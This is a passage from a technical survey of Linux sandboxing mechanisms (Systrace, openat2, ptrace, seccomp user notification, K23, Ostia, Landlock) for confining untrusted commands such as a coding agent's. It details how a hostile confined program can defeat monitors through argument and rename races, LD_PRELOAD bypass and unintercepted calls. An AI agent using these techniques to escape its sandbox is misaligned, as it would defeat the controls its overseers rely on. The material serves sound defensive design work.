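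Ordinary programs don't open files this way, so the sandbox has to make them do so. A monitor could force the target to execute the safe sequence of calls, or replace the target's C library with one that uses this sequence and refuse everything else. A broker could also do the lookup for the target.

### Systrace's answer

In *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, Provos (2003) criticizes Garfinkel's approach for breaking every program that uses a path containing a symbolic link. This is true of the third ban but less fair to the step-by-step lookup, which reads and follows links itself, although a program that bypasses the replacement library would still fail.

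Provos's Systrace resolves the path, rewrites the call and then stops the kernel from following links:

1. The monitor converts the path to canonical form, taking the target's working directory and root directory into account.
2. It checks the canonical path against the policy.
3. It replaces the path in the call with the canonical one, which the kernel keeps in a buffer that the target can only read.
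4. The kernel carries out the call but refuses to follow any symbolic link.

Programs can still use links because Systrace resolves them before the kernel sees the path. If an attacker replaces part of the resolved path with a link after the check, the call fails. For calls that examine a link itself, such as `lstat` and `readlink`, Systrace leaves the last component of the path unresolved.

On a 1.14 GHz Pentium III, opening a file took 5.5 microseconds without Systrace. When the monitor had to make a decision, it took 139 microseconds for a path with one component and 231 for a path with four. A test that unpacked and compiled a program took 31 percent longer with Systrace. It also made about 726,000 system calls instead of 137,000, because OpenBSD had no single call for finding the working directory and Systrace had to make many smaller ones.

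Refusing symbolic links does not prevent renames, so Provos's claim that an attacker can no longer change which object a name refers to seems too strong. Suppose the policy allows writing in `/work/out` but only reading in `/work/ref`, and both directories contain a file called `data.csv`. After Systrace approves a write to `/work/out/data.csv`, another process moves `/work/out` away and renames `/work/ref` to `/work/out`. The kernel finds no symbolic link in the path and opens the protected file for writing.

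A strict policy would treat renaming `/work/ref` as a change to it and block the rename, so the target could not do this alone. But a process outside the sandbox, or one with a different policy, could. A hard link can be swapped in under the same conditions. Provos assumes that the file system is secure, since an attacker who controls it could also change the policy files. This assumption is less suitable for a coding agent, whose main task is to change files and directories.

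Step 3 also works only if the target cannot write to the buffer, but the target could write to the stack gap in the versions that Watson attacked.

### Restricting the lookup itself

The kernel can avoid these problems by enforcing the restrictions during the same path lookup it uses to open the file. Since Linux 5.6, programs can request this with `openat2`. According to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, the call's main purpose is to let trusted programs restrict how the kernel resolves untrusted paths.

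The trusted program first opens a directory and keeps the descriptor:

```
work = open("/work", O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY)

how.flags   = O_RDWR
how.resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS
file = openat2(work, "deps/lib/config.json", how)
```

The descriptor refers to the directory itself, so it stays valid if someone later renames `/work` or puts a link in its place. The program must open the directory before the target can interfere, and keep the descriptor where the target's threads can't replace it. The flags in `how.resolve` apply to every component of the path, unlike `O_NOFOLLOW`.

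| Flag | Meaning | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | The search must never leave the starting directory. Absolute paths and absolute links fail. | Projects with absolute links, even if those lead back into the project |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | The starting directory acts as `/`, so absolute links start there and `..` cannot go above it. | Links that expect the machine's real root, such as one to a library in `/usr` |
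| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | The search fails at any symbolic link, including magic links. | Package managers that link dependencies into a project, and systems on which `/bin` is a link |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | The search fails at any magic link in `/proc`. | Programs that open `/dev/stdin`, or shell commands that pass data through `/dev/fd` |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | The search must not cross into another mount. | Projects with a cache or data directory mounted inside them |

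`RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` currently also refuse magic links, but this may change, according to the manual. A program that depends on this refusal should therefore set `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` explicitly. This is especially important for containers, because a magic link may lead to a file outside the container.

The manual also advises programs to make `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` and `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` optional unless they need them for a specific security purpose. A Linux distribution upgrade may turn a directory into a symbolic link or a mount, which could break programs that always set these flags.

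The component `..` is the hardest part to get right. Suppose the search starts at `/work` and has reached `/work/a/b` when someone moves `b` to `/tmp`. The next `..` would lead to `/tmp`. Comparing each directory with the starting one would not detect the escape, because the search would never pass through `/work` on its way out. According to a patch to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel defends against this by keeping a counter that changes with every rename. If the counter has changed during a search that meets `..`, the search fails. A similar counter covers mounts.

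The program then receives the error `EAGAIN` and may try again. A harmless rename can also trigger this error, so on a machine running a busy build, a program that treats `EAGAIN` as a final refusal will sometimes fail unnecessarily. FreeBSD's earlier flag for the same purpose, `O_BENEATH`, had a bug that made it effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 replaced it with a version based on Linux's.

In the package manager example, a trusted helper could open `deps/lib/config.json` for the formatter, using a descriptor for `/work` and `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. If the link still leads to `../src/lib`, the helper opens the local file. If it leads to `/cache/lib-1.5`, the call fails with `EXDEV`. If the package manager renames the new link into place during the path lookup, the helper may get `EAGAIN` and have to repeat the call. The formatter does not receive a writable descriptor for the shared store in any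 of these cases.

The formatter may also try to read the published version, which the policy permits. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` also blocks this because the link points outside `/work`. To allow the read, the helper would have to read the link itself, continue from a second descriptor for `/cache`, and open the file read-only.

`openat2` only opens files and directories, so to delete or rename something safely, the helper can open the parent directory with `openat2` and pass the resulting descriptor to `unlinkat` or `renameat` with the last component of the path. None of the flags detects a hard link, because the lookup of `/work/notes` never leaves `/work`, even if the file also has names elsewhere.

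The restrictions also apply only to the call that uses them. A monitor could resolve the target's path with `openat2`, find that it stays below `/work`, and then let the target's own `openat` proceed. The kernel would then resolve the path again, without the restrictions, and might reach a different file.

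## What can ptrace and user-notification monitors enforce?

A user-space monitor on Linux can intercept system calls through ptrace or through seccomp user notification, which arrived in Linux 5.0. With either method, the monitor can reliably refuse a call. Approving a call is harder, because the races return if the kernel then executes the target's own call. The monitor can avoid the argument race by performing the operation itself and giving the target the result, which is much easier with user notification than with ptrace.

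### Stopping a program with ptrace

In a ptrace monitor, the supervisor is the tracer. Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* describes how a tracer attaches to a thread and controls it. For an `openat` call, the exchange goes like this:

1. The tracer restarts the target with the request `PTRACE_SYSCALL`, which makes the kernel stop the thread at its next system call.
2. The target calls `openat`. The kernel stops the thread before executing the call and wakes the tracer, which has been waiting in `waitpid`.
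3. The tracer reads the thread's registers and finds the call number, the flags and the address of the path.
4. It reads the path from the target's memory. The basic request for this returns one word at a time, so the sixteen bytes of "/work/notes.txt" take two requests on x86-64.
5. To allow the call, the tracer restarts the thread. To refuse it, the tracer first changes the call number in the saved registers to an invalid one.
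6. The kernel stops the thread again when the call ends. The tracer can now read the result or replace it, for example with the error "permission denied".

The stops at the start and end of a system call look alike to the tracer, so it has to keep track of which comes next. If it loses track, it may mistake the end of one call for the start of the next.

At each stop, the machine switches from the target to the tracer and back. The tracer also makes system calls, at least seven in this example. It must do some of this work even for every `read` and `write`, which a path rule doesn't need to check. In *Clair Obscur*, a study of interception techniques, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) call the overhead of ptrace prohibitive, although they don't time it themselves.

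### Stopping only at chosen calls

A seccomp filter can remove most of these stops. It returns `TRACE` for `openat` and the other calls the policy covers, and `ALLOW` for `read`, `write` and the rest. The tracer sets `PTRACE_O_TRACESECCOMP` and restarts the target with `PTRACE_CONT` instead of `PTRACE_SYSCALL`. The kernel then stops the thread once for each `openat` and not at all for a `read`.

The filter can include a 16-bit number in its return value, and the tracer can retrieve it. For example, a filter might use 1 for calls that open files and 2 for calls that use the network. According to the Linux manual pages, the tracer refuses a call by changing the system call number to -1 and setting the result that the target receives.

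Since Linux 4.8, the kernel has run the filters again after such a stop, a change made by Cook's commit of June 2016. The second run treats `TRACE` as `ALLOW`, because otherwise the call could never proceed. Before this change, a sandbox that let its programs use ptrace was easy to escape, because one confined process could trace another and change its system calls after the filter had run.

### What a hostile program can do to a tracer

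The kernel stops only the thread that made the call, so another thread can overwrite the path after the tracer has read it. The tracer could stop every other thread until the call is over, but some calls depend on those threads. For example, if thread A opens a named pipe for reading, the call normally waits until another thread or process opens the pipe for writing. If thread B was going to do that and the tracer has stopped it, both threads wait forever. Processes outside the tracer's control may also share the memory and be able to overwrite the path.

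When the target stops at the end of the call, the tracer can find out which file the kernel actually opened, but a call with the flag `O_TRUNC` has already emptied the file by then. The target's other threads share its descriptor table, so one of them may also use the new descriptor before the tracer checks it.

A ptrace monitor can also lose control of its targets altogether:

- **New processes:** The tracer must set three separate options to follow children created with `fork`, `vfork` and `clone`. Without them, a child runs untraced.
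- **A dead tracer:** If the tracer crashes, the kernel detaches its targets and normally lets them run on. Since Linux 3.8, the option `PTRACE_O_EXITKILL` makes the kernel kill them instead.
- **Confusing thread IDs:** When one thread of several calls `execve`, the kernel ends the others and gives the survivor the ID of the process's first thread. A tracer that keeps notes for each thread may then apply the wrong ones.

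A `TRACE` filter helps with the first two problems, because the intercepted calls fail if no process is tracing the thread. But the filter does not specify which tracer must be attached. If an untraced child can get a cooperating process to trace it, the kernel will notify that process, which can approve every call. The filter should therefore block `ptrace`. This also prevents an agent from using debuggers such as gdb, but they wouldn't work on a traced program anyway, since a thread can have only one tracer.

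### Moving the monitor into the program

Newer techniques avoid the switch to another process by putting the monitor's code inside the target. In one of them, Syscall User Dispatch (SUD), the kernel sends the thread a signal instead of executing its system call, and a handler in the same process determines what happens to the call. A byte in the target's memory turns this interception on and off.

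Handling a signal for every call is still slow, so other tools rewrite the program's machine code. The x86-64 `syscall` instruction is only two bytes long, and a jump to an arbitrary address needs more. zpoline replaces `syscall` with a two-byte instruction that calls the address in `rax`. `rax` then contains the call number, so an `openat` call goes to address 257. zpoline fills the first few hundred bytes of memory with instructions that do nothing, and execution continues through them into the monitor's code.

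Gómez Moreno and colleagues found that zpoline misses code that the program loads or generates later. It can also mistake data for an instruction and overwrite it. Its successor, lazypoline, uses SUD to find each `syscall` instruction when the program first executes it, and then rewrites that instruction. An attacker can trick lazypoline by jumping to data that happens to contain the two bytes that encode `syscall`.

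Both tools are loaded into a program through the environment variable `LD_PRELOAD`, which names a library to load at startup. If a program starts another one with an empty environment, the new program runs without the monitor. The researchers first noticed this when one of their own test programs did it by accident. Even when the library does load, the program has already made system calls by then. The simple command `ls` makes more than 100 before the library loads.

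Their own tool, K23, first does a trial run with harmless inputs to record where the program's `syscall` instructions are. It found 7 for the command `pwd` and 92 for the database Redis. In later runs, a ptrace tracer monitors the program from its first instruction until K23's library is ready, then detaches. The library rewrites only the recorded instructions, and SUD catches any others. K23 reattaches the tracer before each `execve`.

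To measure the slowdown, the researchers made 100 million calls with an unused system call number, so the kernel did almost no work. They also ran Redis, SQLite and two web servers. The table gives the average speed of these programs as a percentage of their normal speed.

| Method | Time per call, compared with no interception | Speed of real programs |
|---|---|---|
| zpoline, default | 1.13 times | 98.9% |
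| K23, default | 1.28 times | 98.6% |
| lazypoline | 1.38 times | 98.3% |
| K23, most protected version | 1.39 times | 97.9% |
| SUD alone | 15.30 times | 56.7% |

The monitor in these tests only passed each call on, so the figures leave out the time a policy check would take. The table has no row for ptrace, but the paper describes it as slower than SUD.

The researchers conclude that K23 suits a wide range of uses. It suits sandboxing hostile code only if some other mechanism protects the monitor's data, which is in the target's own memory. They state this assumption but don't test it. If the target could change the byte that controls SUD, for instance, it could turn off interception for any instruction that K23 had not rewritten.

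Intercepting every call does not prevent the argument race either. But K23's library makes the real call itself, so it could pass the address of its own copy of the path instead of the original address. This would prevent the race if the copy were in memory that the target can't change, so it depends on the same protection.

### A user notification from call to reply

In user notification, the monitor stays in a separate process, and the kernel gives it a channel for receiving calls and answering them. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the procedure:

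1. The future target installs a seccomp filter with the flag `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_NEW_LISTENER`. The kernel returns a listener, a file descriptor through which someone can receive notifications.
2. The supervisor obtains a copy of the listener, for example through a local socket.
3. The target makes a call for which the filter returns `USER_NOTIF`. The kernel puts the thread to sleep without executing the call.
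4. The supervisor receives a notification through the listener. It contains the thread's ID, the same 64-byte record that the filter had, and a cookie, a number that identifies this one notification.
5. If an argument is a path, the supervisor opens `/proc/TID/mem`, where TID is the thread's ID. This file gives access to the target's memory, and the supervisor reads the path from the address in the record.
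6. The supervisor sends a reply with the same cookie. The reply contains a return value, an error number or the continue flag.
7. The kernel wakes the thread. With the continue flag, it executes the original call. Otherwise the target receives the supervisor's value or error, as if the kernel had produced it.

Any process that holds the listener can answer the notifications, so the untrusted program must never get it. A launcher can install the filter, pass the listener to the supervisor and then start the untrusted command with `execve`. The kernel marks the listener close-on-exec, so `execve` closes the launcher's copy but leaves the filter in force.

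If the supervisor crashes, the intercepted calls fail with `ENOSYS`. This is a safer default than ptrace's, which lets the target keep running untraced unless the tracer was configured otherwise.

A thread can have only one filter with a listener. This stops a target from adding its own listener, but it also prevents two supervisors from watching the same thread. An agent sandbox may therefore fail inside a container whose manager already uses notifications. In 2020, Cook expected this limit would have to change one day (quoted in Kerrisk, 2020, *For review*, a draft of the manual page). The May 2025 edition of the manual page still lists the limit.

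### Three dangers and one cookie

The supervisor works from a thread ID and a memory address, and both can become out of date while it evaluates the call. It can use the `SECCOMP_IOCTL_NOTIF_ID_VALID` operation to check whether a cookie is still valid, which means the target still exists and its call is still waiting for a reply. This check protects against two of the three dangers.

A supervisor can read the wrong program's memory if the kernel reuses a thread ID. Suppose thread 4711 makes a call and dies before the supervisor has opened its memory. The kernel may give the number 4711 to a new thread in an unrelated program, and the supervisor would then read that program's memory through `/proc/4711/mem`. To prevent this, the supervisor opens the file first and then checks the cookie. If the cookie is valid, the file belongs to the right process. The open file can't later switch to another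 process, and if the target dies, the read returns nothing.

A signal can interrupt the sleeping thread and end its system call early. Suppose the target calls `mount` with a path stored on its stack, the memory for a function's temporary data. If a signal ends the call, the target may go on to other functions that reuse that part of the stack. The supervisor then reads whatever bytes are there and might try to mount something with them. To prevent this, the supervisor must check the cookie again after reading the path and before using it.

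While thread A waits, thread B overwrites the path argument. Thread A's call is still pending, so its cookie is still valid, and rechecking the cookie doesn't detect the change. If the supervisor then sends a continue response, the kernel reads the new path.

The safe order is as follows:

```
open /proc/TID/mem
check the cookie          # is this still the right process?
read the path into a private copy
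check the cookie again    # was the call still waiting?
decide, and act only on the private copy
send the reply
```

A signal can still arrive after the second check. The supervisor may then create a directory for a call that the signal has already interrupted, and the supervisor's reply fails with `ENOENT`. If the target has asked the kernel to restart interrupted calls, the supervisor gets a second notification for the same `mkdir`. It tries again and finds that the directory exists, so the target receives an error although its request succeeded. To avoid this, the supervisor has to record what it has done or undo it.

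### The manual's mkdir program

Linux man-pages includes an example program that uses both kinds of approval. Its filter sends every `mkdir` call to a supervisor and allows all other calls. The supervisor copies the path with both cookie checks and looks at how it begins:

| Path begins with | Supervisor's action | What the target receives |
|---|---|---|
| `/tmp/` | creates the directory itself | the supervisor's result |
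| `./` | sends a continue response | the kernel's result |
| anything else | refuses | "operation not supported" |

For `/tmp/x`, the target's `mkdir` returns 6, the length of the path, where a real `mkdir` would return 0. This odd value was chosen to show that it comes from the supervisor.

The `./` branch is open to the argument race. The example's target has only one thread, so the demonstration runs as intended, but a program with two threads could do this:

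| Step | Event | Path in the target's memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread A calls `mkdir`. | `./sub` |
| 2 | The supervisor reads the path, and both cookie checks succeed. | `./sub` |
| 3 | Thread B overwrites the path. | `/xxx` |
| 4 | The supervisor sends a continue response. | `/xxx` |
| 5 | The kernel copies the path and tries to create the directory. | `/xxx` |

The supervisor would have refused `/xxx` if it had read that path in step 2. Now only the kernel's ordinary permission checks can prevent the directory from being created. Timing is not a major obstacle, since Watson won such races in windows of a few microseconds, and this window lasts as long as the supervisor takes to answer.

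In the `/tmp/` branch, thread B can overwrite the path any number of times, but the supervisor checks and uses its own copy, and the kernel never reads the target's version.

This branch would still be a poor path rule. The path `/tmp/../home/alice/new` begins with `/tmp/`, so the supervisor would create a directory in Alice's home, using its own permissions. A symbolic link inside `/tmp` could have the same effect. The supervisor also looks up the path from its own root directory, which may not be the target's. The supervisor should open the parent directory with `openat2` and `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, starting from a descriptor for `/tmp`, and then call `mkdirat`.

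A target can bypass the example program even more simply by calling `mkdirat`, which the filter does not intercept, to create any directory its user may create. The manual describes the program as "somewhat contrived" and uses it only to demonstrate the interface, but a sandbox that copies the code will have the same gaps.

### Opening a file for the target

For `mkdir`, the supervisor only has to return a number, but for `openat` it must give the target an open file. Since Linux 5.9, it can do this with `SECCOMP_IOCTL_NOTIF_ADDFD` (ADDFD), which copies one of the supervisor's descriptors into the target's descriptor table.

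Suppose the target wants to write to `/work/notes.txt`, and the supervisor has held a descriptor for `/work` since before the target started:

1. The supervisor copies the path and checks the cookie before and after reading it.
2. It removes the prefix `/work/` and opens `notes.txt` with `openat2` and `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, starting from its own descriptor.
3. It can now examine the open file, for example to refuse a device or a file with several hard links.
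4. It uses ADDFD to place the descriptor into the target, say as number 3.
5. It replies with the return value 3 and closes its own copy.

From the target's point of view, `openat` has worked normally. It can read and write through descriptor 3 without involving the supervisor again.

When a supervisor approves an `openat` with a continue response, it approves a name that the kernel then looks up again. With ADDFD, the target receives a descriptor for the file that the supervisor has already opened and examined. That descriptor still refers to the same file if someone later changes the path, replaces a link or renames a directory. ADDFD doesn't protect the supervisor's own lookup, so if the supervisor checks the path's text and then uses an ordinary `open`, someone could swap a link between those two steps.

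The sample code for this operation in the Linux man-pages passes the target's first argument straight to the supervisor's own `openat`. That argument is the descriptor of the starting directory, and each process has its own descriptor numbering, so descriptor 5 may refer to `/work/src` in the target but to a log directory in the supervisor. The sample therefore works only for absolute paths, for which the kernel ignores this argument. For a relative path, the supervisor needs its own descriptor for the target's starting directory and must check that the policy allows that directory.

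A signal can also interrupt the target between steps 4 and 5, leaving it with a descriptor whose number its program never received. If the kernel then restarts the call, the supervisor adds a second descriptor. Since Linux 5.14, the flag `SECCOMP_ADDFD_FLAG_SEND` combines both steps, so the target gets either the descriptor and the reply or neither.

A supervisor cannot easily revoke a file descriptor after giving it to the target. The target may keep the descriptor open for hours or pass it to another process, so a rule that changes during a session applies only to files opened later.

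The overhead is tolerable for most commands, because the filter can let reads and writes through without a notification. A build that opens thousands of small files will slow down more than a program that opens one large file.

### Does the manual rule out security policies?

Linux man-pages seems to forbid using seccomp user notification for enforcement, stating that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call" because such decisions are open to races.

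The first draft had no such warning. *For review* (Kerrisk, 2020), posted in September 2020, described the continue response as useful when a supervisor has "verified that the system call is acceptable". Several kernel developers, including Horn, Cook and Brauner, commented on the draft. Kerrisk posted a second draft four weeks later that included the warning. The current page describes the continue response as being for cases where the supervisor has decided that the call doesn't need emulation.

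The ban is broader than the reason given for it, which is that an attacker can rewrite the arguments while the target waits. That reason applies to the continue response, but not to a supervisor that answers every path call with a refusal or with a file it has opened itself, because the kernel then never acts on the target's copy of the path. A supervisor can enforce path rules if it never bases a decision to continue a call on what it read in the target's memory, looks up paths safely, and intercepts every call that takes one. Garfinkel and colleagues built Ostia around much the same idea long before Linux had notifications.

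According to the manual, a target could also bypass the supervisor by installing another filter whose action takes precedence over `USER_NOTIF`. The kernel does not execute the call under any such action, so the target can't open a forbidden file this way, though it can hide the attempted call from the supervisor's log.

Relying on notifications for enforcement still calls for caution, because the developers designed them to let a privileged supervisor do things for a container that the container may not do itself. If the container asks to mount a disk, the supervisor can perform the mount. If it asks to mount a temporary file system, which it may do on its own, the supervisor sends a continue response. A hostile container could then change the request to name the disk, but the kernel makes its own check and would refuse because the container lacks the privilege.

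An agent sandbox often has no such second check, because the agent usually runs with all the rights of the user who started it. If the supervisor wrongly allows a single path-based system call to continue, that call may expose the user's SSH keys.

A supervisor can safely continue some calls even without another check, if its decision depends only on numbers in registers and on its own records. For example, to enforce the rule "no network after reading a secret", the supervisor opens the secret file for the target, so it knows when to start refusing `socket` calls for internet addresses. Before that, it can continue them, because the address family is passed in a register. It must also refuse to open the secret while any process that could receive the data still has an internet socket.

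If the register contains a descriptor number, letting the call continue is risky because of the race with `dup2`. The supervisor should treat the call like one with a path and work on its own copy of the descriptor.

### Calls that are hard to make for someone else

Opening a file on behalf of another process works well because the result is a descriptor, which the supervisor can hand over. Other calls wait for a long time, write into the caller's memory or change the caller itself:

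| Call | Difficulty | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| `connect` | The socket belongs to the target. | Obtain a copy of the descriptor and connect that. Both descriptors refer to the same socket. |
| `accept` | The call may wait indefinitely. | Wait in a separate thread, and watch for the target abandoning the call. |
| `stat`, which reports a file's size and dates | The result belongs in the target's memory. | Continue the call, and accept that the target may learn such details about any file. |
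| `chdir` | The call changes the caller's working directory. | Continue it, and look up later relative paths from the directory where the target really is. |
| `clone` | The new process would be the supervisor's child. | Continue it, since the flags are in a register. |
| `execve` | The new program would replace the supervisor. | Continue it, with the races described below. |

A blocking system call can stall a whole sandbox if the supervisor makes the call for the target and handles one notification at a time. Suppose one command opens a named pipe for reading and another is about to open it for writing. The supervisor will wait inside the first `openat` and never get to the second. The target can cause this deliberately, but ordinary shell scripts that use named pipes can also trigger it. Linux man-pages discusses the same problem for `accept`. If a signal cancels the target's call, the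 supervisor receives no notice and may go on waiting, occupying a network port that the target wants to use again.

For `stat`, the supervisor could look up the file's metadata itself and write it into the target's memory. According to the manual, such a write is never safe, because the target may have abandoned the call and reused that memory. A notification monitor can therefore keep a key file's contents secret but can't easily hide that the file exists.

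The hardest call to handle is `execve`, which replaces the program running in the calling process. If the supervisor called it on the target's behalf, it would replace its own program and leave the target's unchanged. Nor can the supervisor get the right effect by returning a descriptor or number to the target. It can only refuse the call or let it continue, and the path, arguments and environment are all in memory that other threads can change after the supervisor checks them. So a notification monitor can't reliably allow `git` while refusing `curl`.

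This matters less if the policy covers only files. The new program inherits the filter, so the supervisor also handles the files it opens. The user can then let the agent start any program and rely on the restrictions that apply to all of them.

If a rule does name programs, it is better to check them after `execve` has loaded the new program and before its first instruction runs. The ptrace option `PTRACE_O_TRACEEXEC` makes the kernel stop the process at this point. According to Linux man-pages, the process's other threads are gone by then, except perhaps its first thread, which is about to disappear. The new program has fresh memory containing the kernel's own copy of the arguments, so the tracer can read them without a thread of the old program changing them. The tracer can look up the loaded file through `/proc/TID/exe`. For a script, this file is the interpreter, so the tracer has to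 find the script's name among the arguments. The old program no longer exists, so the tracer can't return an error to it and has to kill the process instead.

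## Which designs check the object that is actually used?

A tracer that inspects a program just after `execve` has loaded it is inspecting the file that the kernel loaded. Other designs achieve the same for file access in general. A broker opens the file itself and passes the open file descriptor to the program. A check inside the kernel can run after the path lookup, on the file that the lookup found. In a mount namespace, a forbidden file may have no path, so no check is needed.

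### Ostia and Plash

After their experience with Janus, Garfinkel and colleagues built Ostia so that a confined program cannot open files or create sockets itself. Ostia consists of a small kernel module, a library inside the target, and one broker process for each target process. Opening a file works like this:

1. The program calls `open` as usual. The kernel module doesn't execute the call and instead redirects the thread into the library.
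2. The library sends the path to the broker as a message through a local socket.
3. The broker checks the path against the policy and, if the policy allows it, opens the file.
4. The broker sends the open descriptor back through the socket, and the library returns its number to the program.

The program then reads and writes through the descriptor without the broker. A hostile program can overwrite the library, since both share the same memory, but it gains nothing because the module still blocks the direct call and the broker still checks every request. Libraries loaded through `LD_PRELOAD` start late, but Ostia's own loader puts its library in place before any of the program's code runs, including the code that loads other libraries.

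Ostia's broker executes system calls on the program's behalf, and any design that does this rules out the argument race. Ostia also removes the races over a shared working directory that kept Janus from supporting multithreaded programs. `chdir` calls go to the broker, which maintains the working directory itself. If several threads share a directory, each thread's broker picks up changes only between requests.

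The broker handles descriptors similarly. To bind a socket, the library sends the socket's descriptor to the broker, which then holds its own reference to the socket. If another thread calls `dup2` to put a different socket under the old number, the broker's reference still points to the original socket. The broker can also query the kernel for the socket's type, so it doesn't need records like those that led Janus to confuse TCP and UDP sockets.

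`execve` remains an exception, because a broker cannot replace another process's program. Ostia's module therefore adds `fexecve`, which starts a program from an open descriptor instead of a path.

Mark Seaborn's Plash uses much the same design without a kernel module. It replaces the C library's file functions with versions that send requests to a server process. The sandboxed program runs under a separate user ID with an almost empty root directory. If it bypasses the library and calls `open` directly, it can't find the files it needs and fails, even if it is harmless.

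Current Linux needs neither Ostia's module nor a special library, because a supervisor can answer an `openat` notification with a descriptor through ADDFD.

### The broker's own path lookup

A broker does not prevent semantic races automatically. Garfinkel and colleagues write that a broker that opened files naively would have the same races as any carelessly written program.

Unlike Janus, the broker can choose how to open the file. Ostia follows the established Unix methods for opening files safely, such as moving through the directories with `chdir`. On current Linux, `openat2` can restrict the whole lookup in one call. The broker has to take similar care with `rename`, `chmod` and `mkdir`, which change the file system without giving it a descriptor to examine first.

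A broker's mistakes matter more than those of a monitor that only filters calls, because the broker acts with its own rights. If it opens the wrong file, the kernel treats the request as a legitimate one from a trusted process. In Ostia, confined programs run without privileges, and before acting for a program, the broker takes on the user and group identity that the program would otherwise have had. The kernel's ordinary permission checks therefore still protect other users' files, but they don't stop the broker from mistakenly opening the user's own sensitive files, such as SSH keys.

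Because the broker does more, the kernel part, where bugs do the most damage, can be small. Ostia's kernel module has about 200 lines of C, compared with 1,400 in the later Janus module, and took days instead of weeks to write. The broker has about 3,200 lines.

Garfinkel and colleagues measured both systems on a laptop with a 1.8 GHz processor:

| Test | No sandbox | Later Janus | Ostia |
|---|---|---|---|
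| Open one file | 3.92 µs | 20.42 µs | 31.16 µs |
| Serve 5,000 web pages | 10.85 s | 10.88 s | 10.90 s |
| Decompress 31 MB | 3.13 s | 3.13 s | 3.13 s |
| Unpack, configure and compile gzip | 8.12 s | 8.78 s | 10.11 s |

Opening a file takes almost eight times as long under Ostia, but most programs spend little of their time opening files. The build is the worst case, with 24.5 percent overhead. The paper treats this as tolerable partly because people seldom build untrusted software. Coding agents build software routinely, so the build figure is more relevant to them, although it comes from old hardware and unoptimised code.

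Giving each process its own broker helped Ostia under load. In a test that divided a million file openings among up to 100 processes, Ostia took about 32 seconds regardless of the number of processes. Janus, which used a single monitor for all of them, took 21 seconds with one process and 376 seconds with 100. Ostia also needs separate brokers so that one blocking call doesn't stall every program.

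### Hooks after the lookup

An LSM hook checks the file that the program will use, without a second process. After looking up the path, the kernel calls the hook with a data structure that represents the file and records the directory entry and mount through which the kernel reached it. If every active security module allows the access, the program receives a descriptor for that same file. Changing the path argument or a link after the check therefore cannot redirect an approved access.

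Users write rules about paths, but the hook gives the security module a file. SELinux avoids this problem by storing a label with each file and basing its rules on labels. AppArmor reconstructs the full path from the directory entry and compares it with patterns. Administrators normally install the policies for both, so an ordinary user cannot rely on them to confine one command. Landlock was designed to let ordinary users do this.

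Security modules are also limited to checking operations for which the kernel has a hook. For example, Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* explains that Landlock could not restrict connections to local sockets with a file path until the kernel gained a new hook. Until then, a confined program could connect to any such socket its user had permission to use, including the socket of an SSH agent, which signs logins with the user's keys.

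### Building a Landlock policy

Mickaël Salaün, whose 2016 patches for path checks in seccomp Cook had turned down, describes Landlock's current design in the kernel's user documentation. According to Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, a process builds a ruleset, adds rules to it and then applies it to itself. A launcher for an agent's commands could do this:

```
rules = landlock_create_ruleset(handled = all file rights this kernel knows)

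landlock_add_rule(rules, open("/usr",   O_PATH), read, list, execute)
landlock_add_rule(rules, open("/cache", O_PATH), read, list)
landlock_add_rule(rules, open("/work",  O_PATH), all file rights)

set no_new_privs
landlock_restrict_self(rules)
execve the command
```

The `handled` field lists the kinds of access the ruleset controls. Landlock denies all of these by default, and the rules grant some back for particular directories. With one exception, Landlock does not restrict rights missing from `handled`, so a program built for today's kernel does not face stricter limits on a newer one. A real command would also need access to a few other places, such as `/dev/null` and a temporary directory.

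A Landlock rule identifies a directory by a file descriptor, not a path string, and covers everything below that directory. When a program opens a file, Landlock starts at the file and goes up through its parent directories, collecting the rights granted by rules along the way. If these include every right the program needs, the access succeeds.

In the earlier package manager example, the formatter tries to write to `/work/deps/lib/config.json` just as the link at `lib` changes to point into `/cache`, so the kernel's lookup ends at `/cache/lib-1.5/config.json`. Landlock walks up the directory tree from that file, finds only the read rule on `/cache`, and refuses the write. It would allow a read, whereas `RESOLVE_BENEATH` with a descriptor for `/work` would refuse both.

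A Landlock rule stays with its directory when the directory is renamed, so Landlock also handles the rename that defeats Systrace. Suppose one rule makes `/work/out` writable, another makes `/work/ref` readable, and no rule covers `/work` itself. A process outside the sandbox moves `out` away and renames `ref` to `out`. When the target then tries to open `/work/out/data.csv` for writing, Landlock applies the rule for the directory formerly called `ref` and refuses the open.

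If a build deletes `/work/out` and creates a new directory with the same name, the old rule does not apply to the new directory, which can surprise users who expect rules to follow names. A launcher also can't add a rule for a directory that doesn't exist yet, because it has nothing to open. It has to grant rights on the parent directory instead.

Moving a file can change the rights that apply to it, because it gets new parent directories. Landlock has a separate right, `REFER`, for renaming or linking a file into another directory. This right is the exception mentioned above: Landlock denies it even if the ruleset does not list it. Both directories need the right, and the file must not gain any access through the move. A program that may only read `~/.bashrc` therefore cannot create a hard link to it in `/work` and write through the link. But if such a link already exists, Landlock starts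 from the name the program used, so the permissive rule on `/work` applies and the program can write to the file.

### Inheritance and layers

Child processes inherit the restrictions and keep them across `execve`, and no process can remove them. A confined process can only add another ruleset, which forms a new layer. An access then succeeds only if every layer and the kernel's other permission checks allow it. For example, if the launcher makes `/work` writable and a test program confines itself further to `/work/tmp`, the test program can write only to `/work/tmp`, while the launcher's other commands can still write anywhere in `/work`. A thread can have at most 16 layers.

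As with seccomp, an unprivileged process must set `no_new_privs` before it can restrict itself with Landlock. Once confined, it can use ptrace only on processes under the same or stricter Landlock restrictions. This limit also keeps it from reaching other processes' open files through the magic links in `/proc`.

Landlock lets a program give up access as it runs, as stacked seccomp filters do, but it has no rule that automatically removes network access when the program opens a file containing a secret.

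### Where a correct object is not enough

Watson's caveat about checks built into the kernel also applies to Landlock. The kernel can supply the right object and hold suitable locks, but the module's logic must still be correct.

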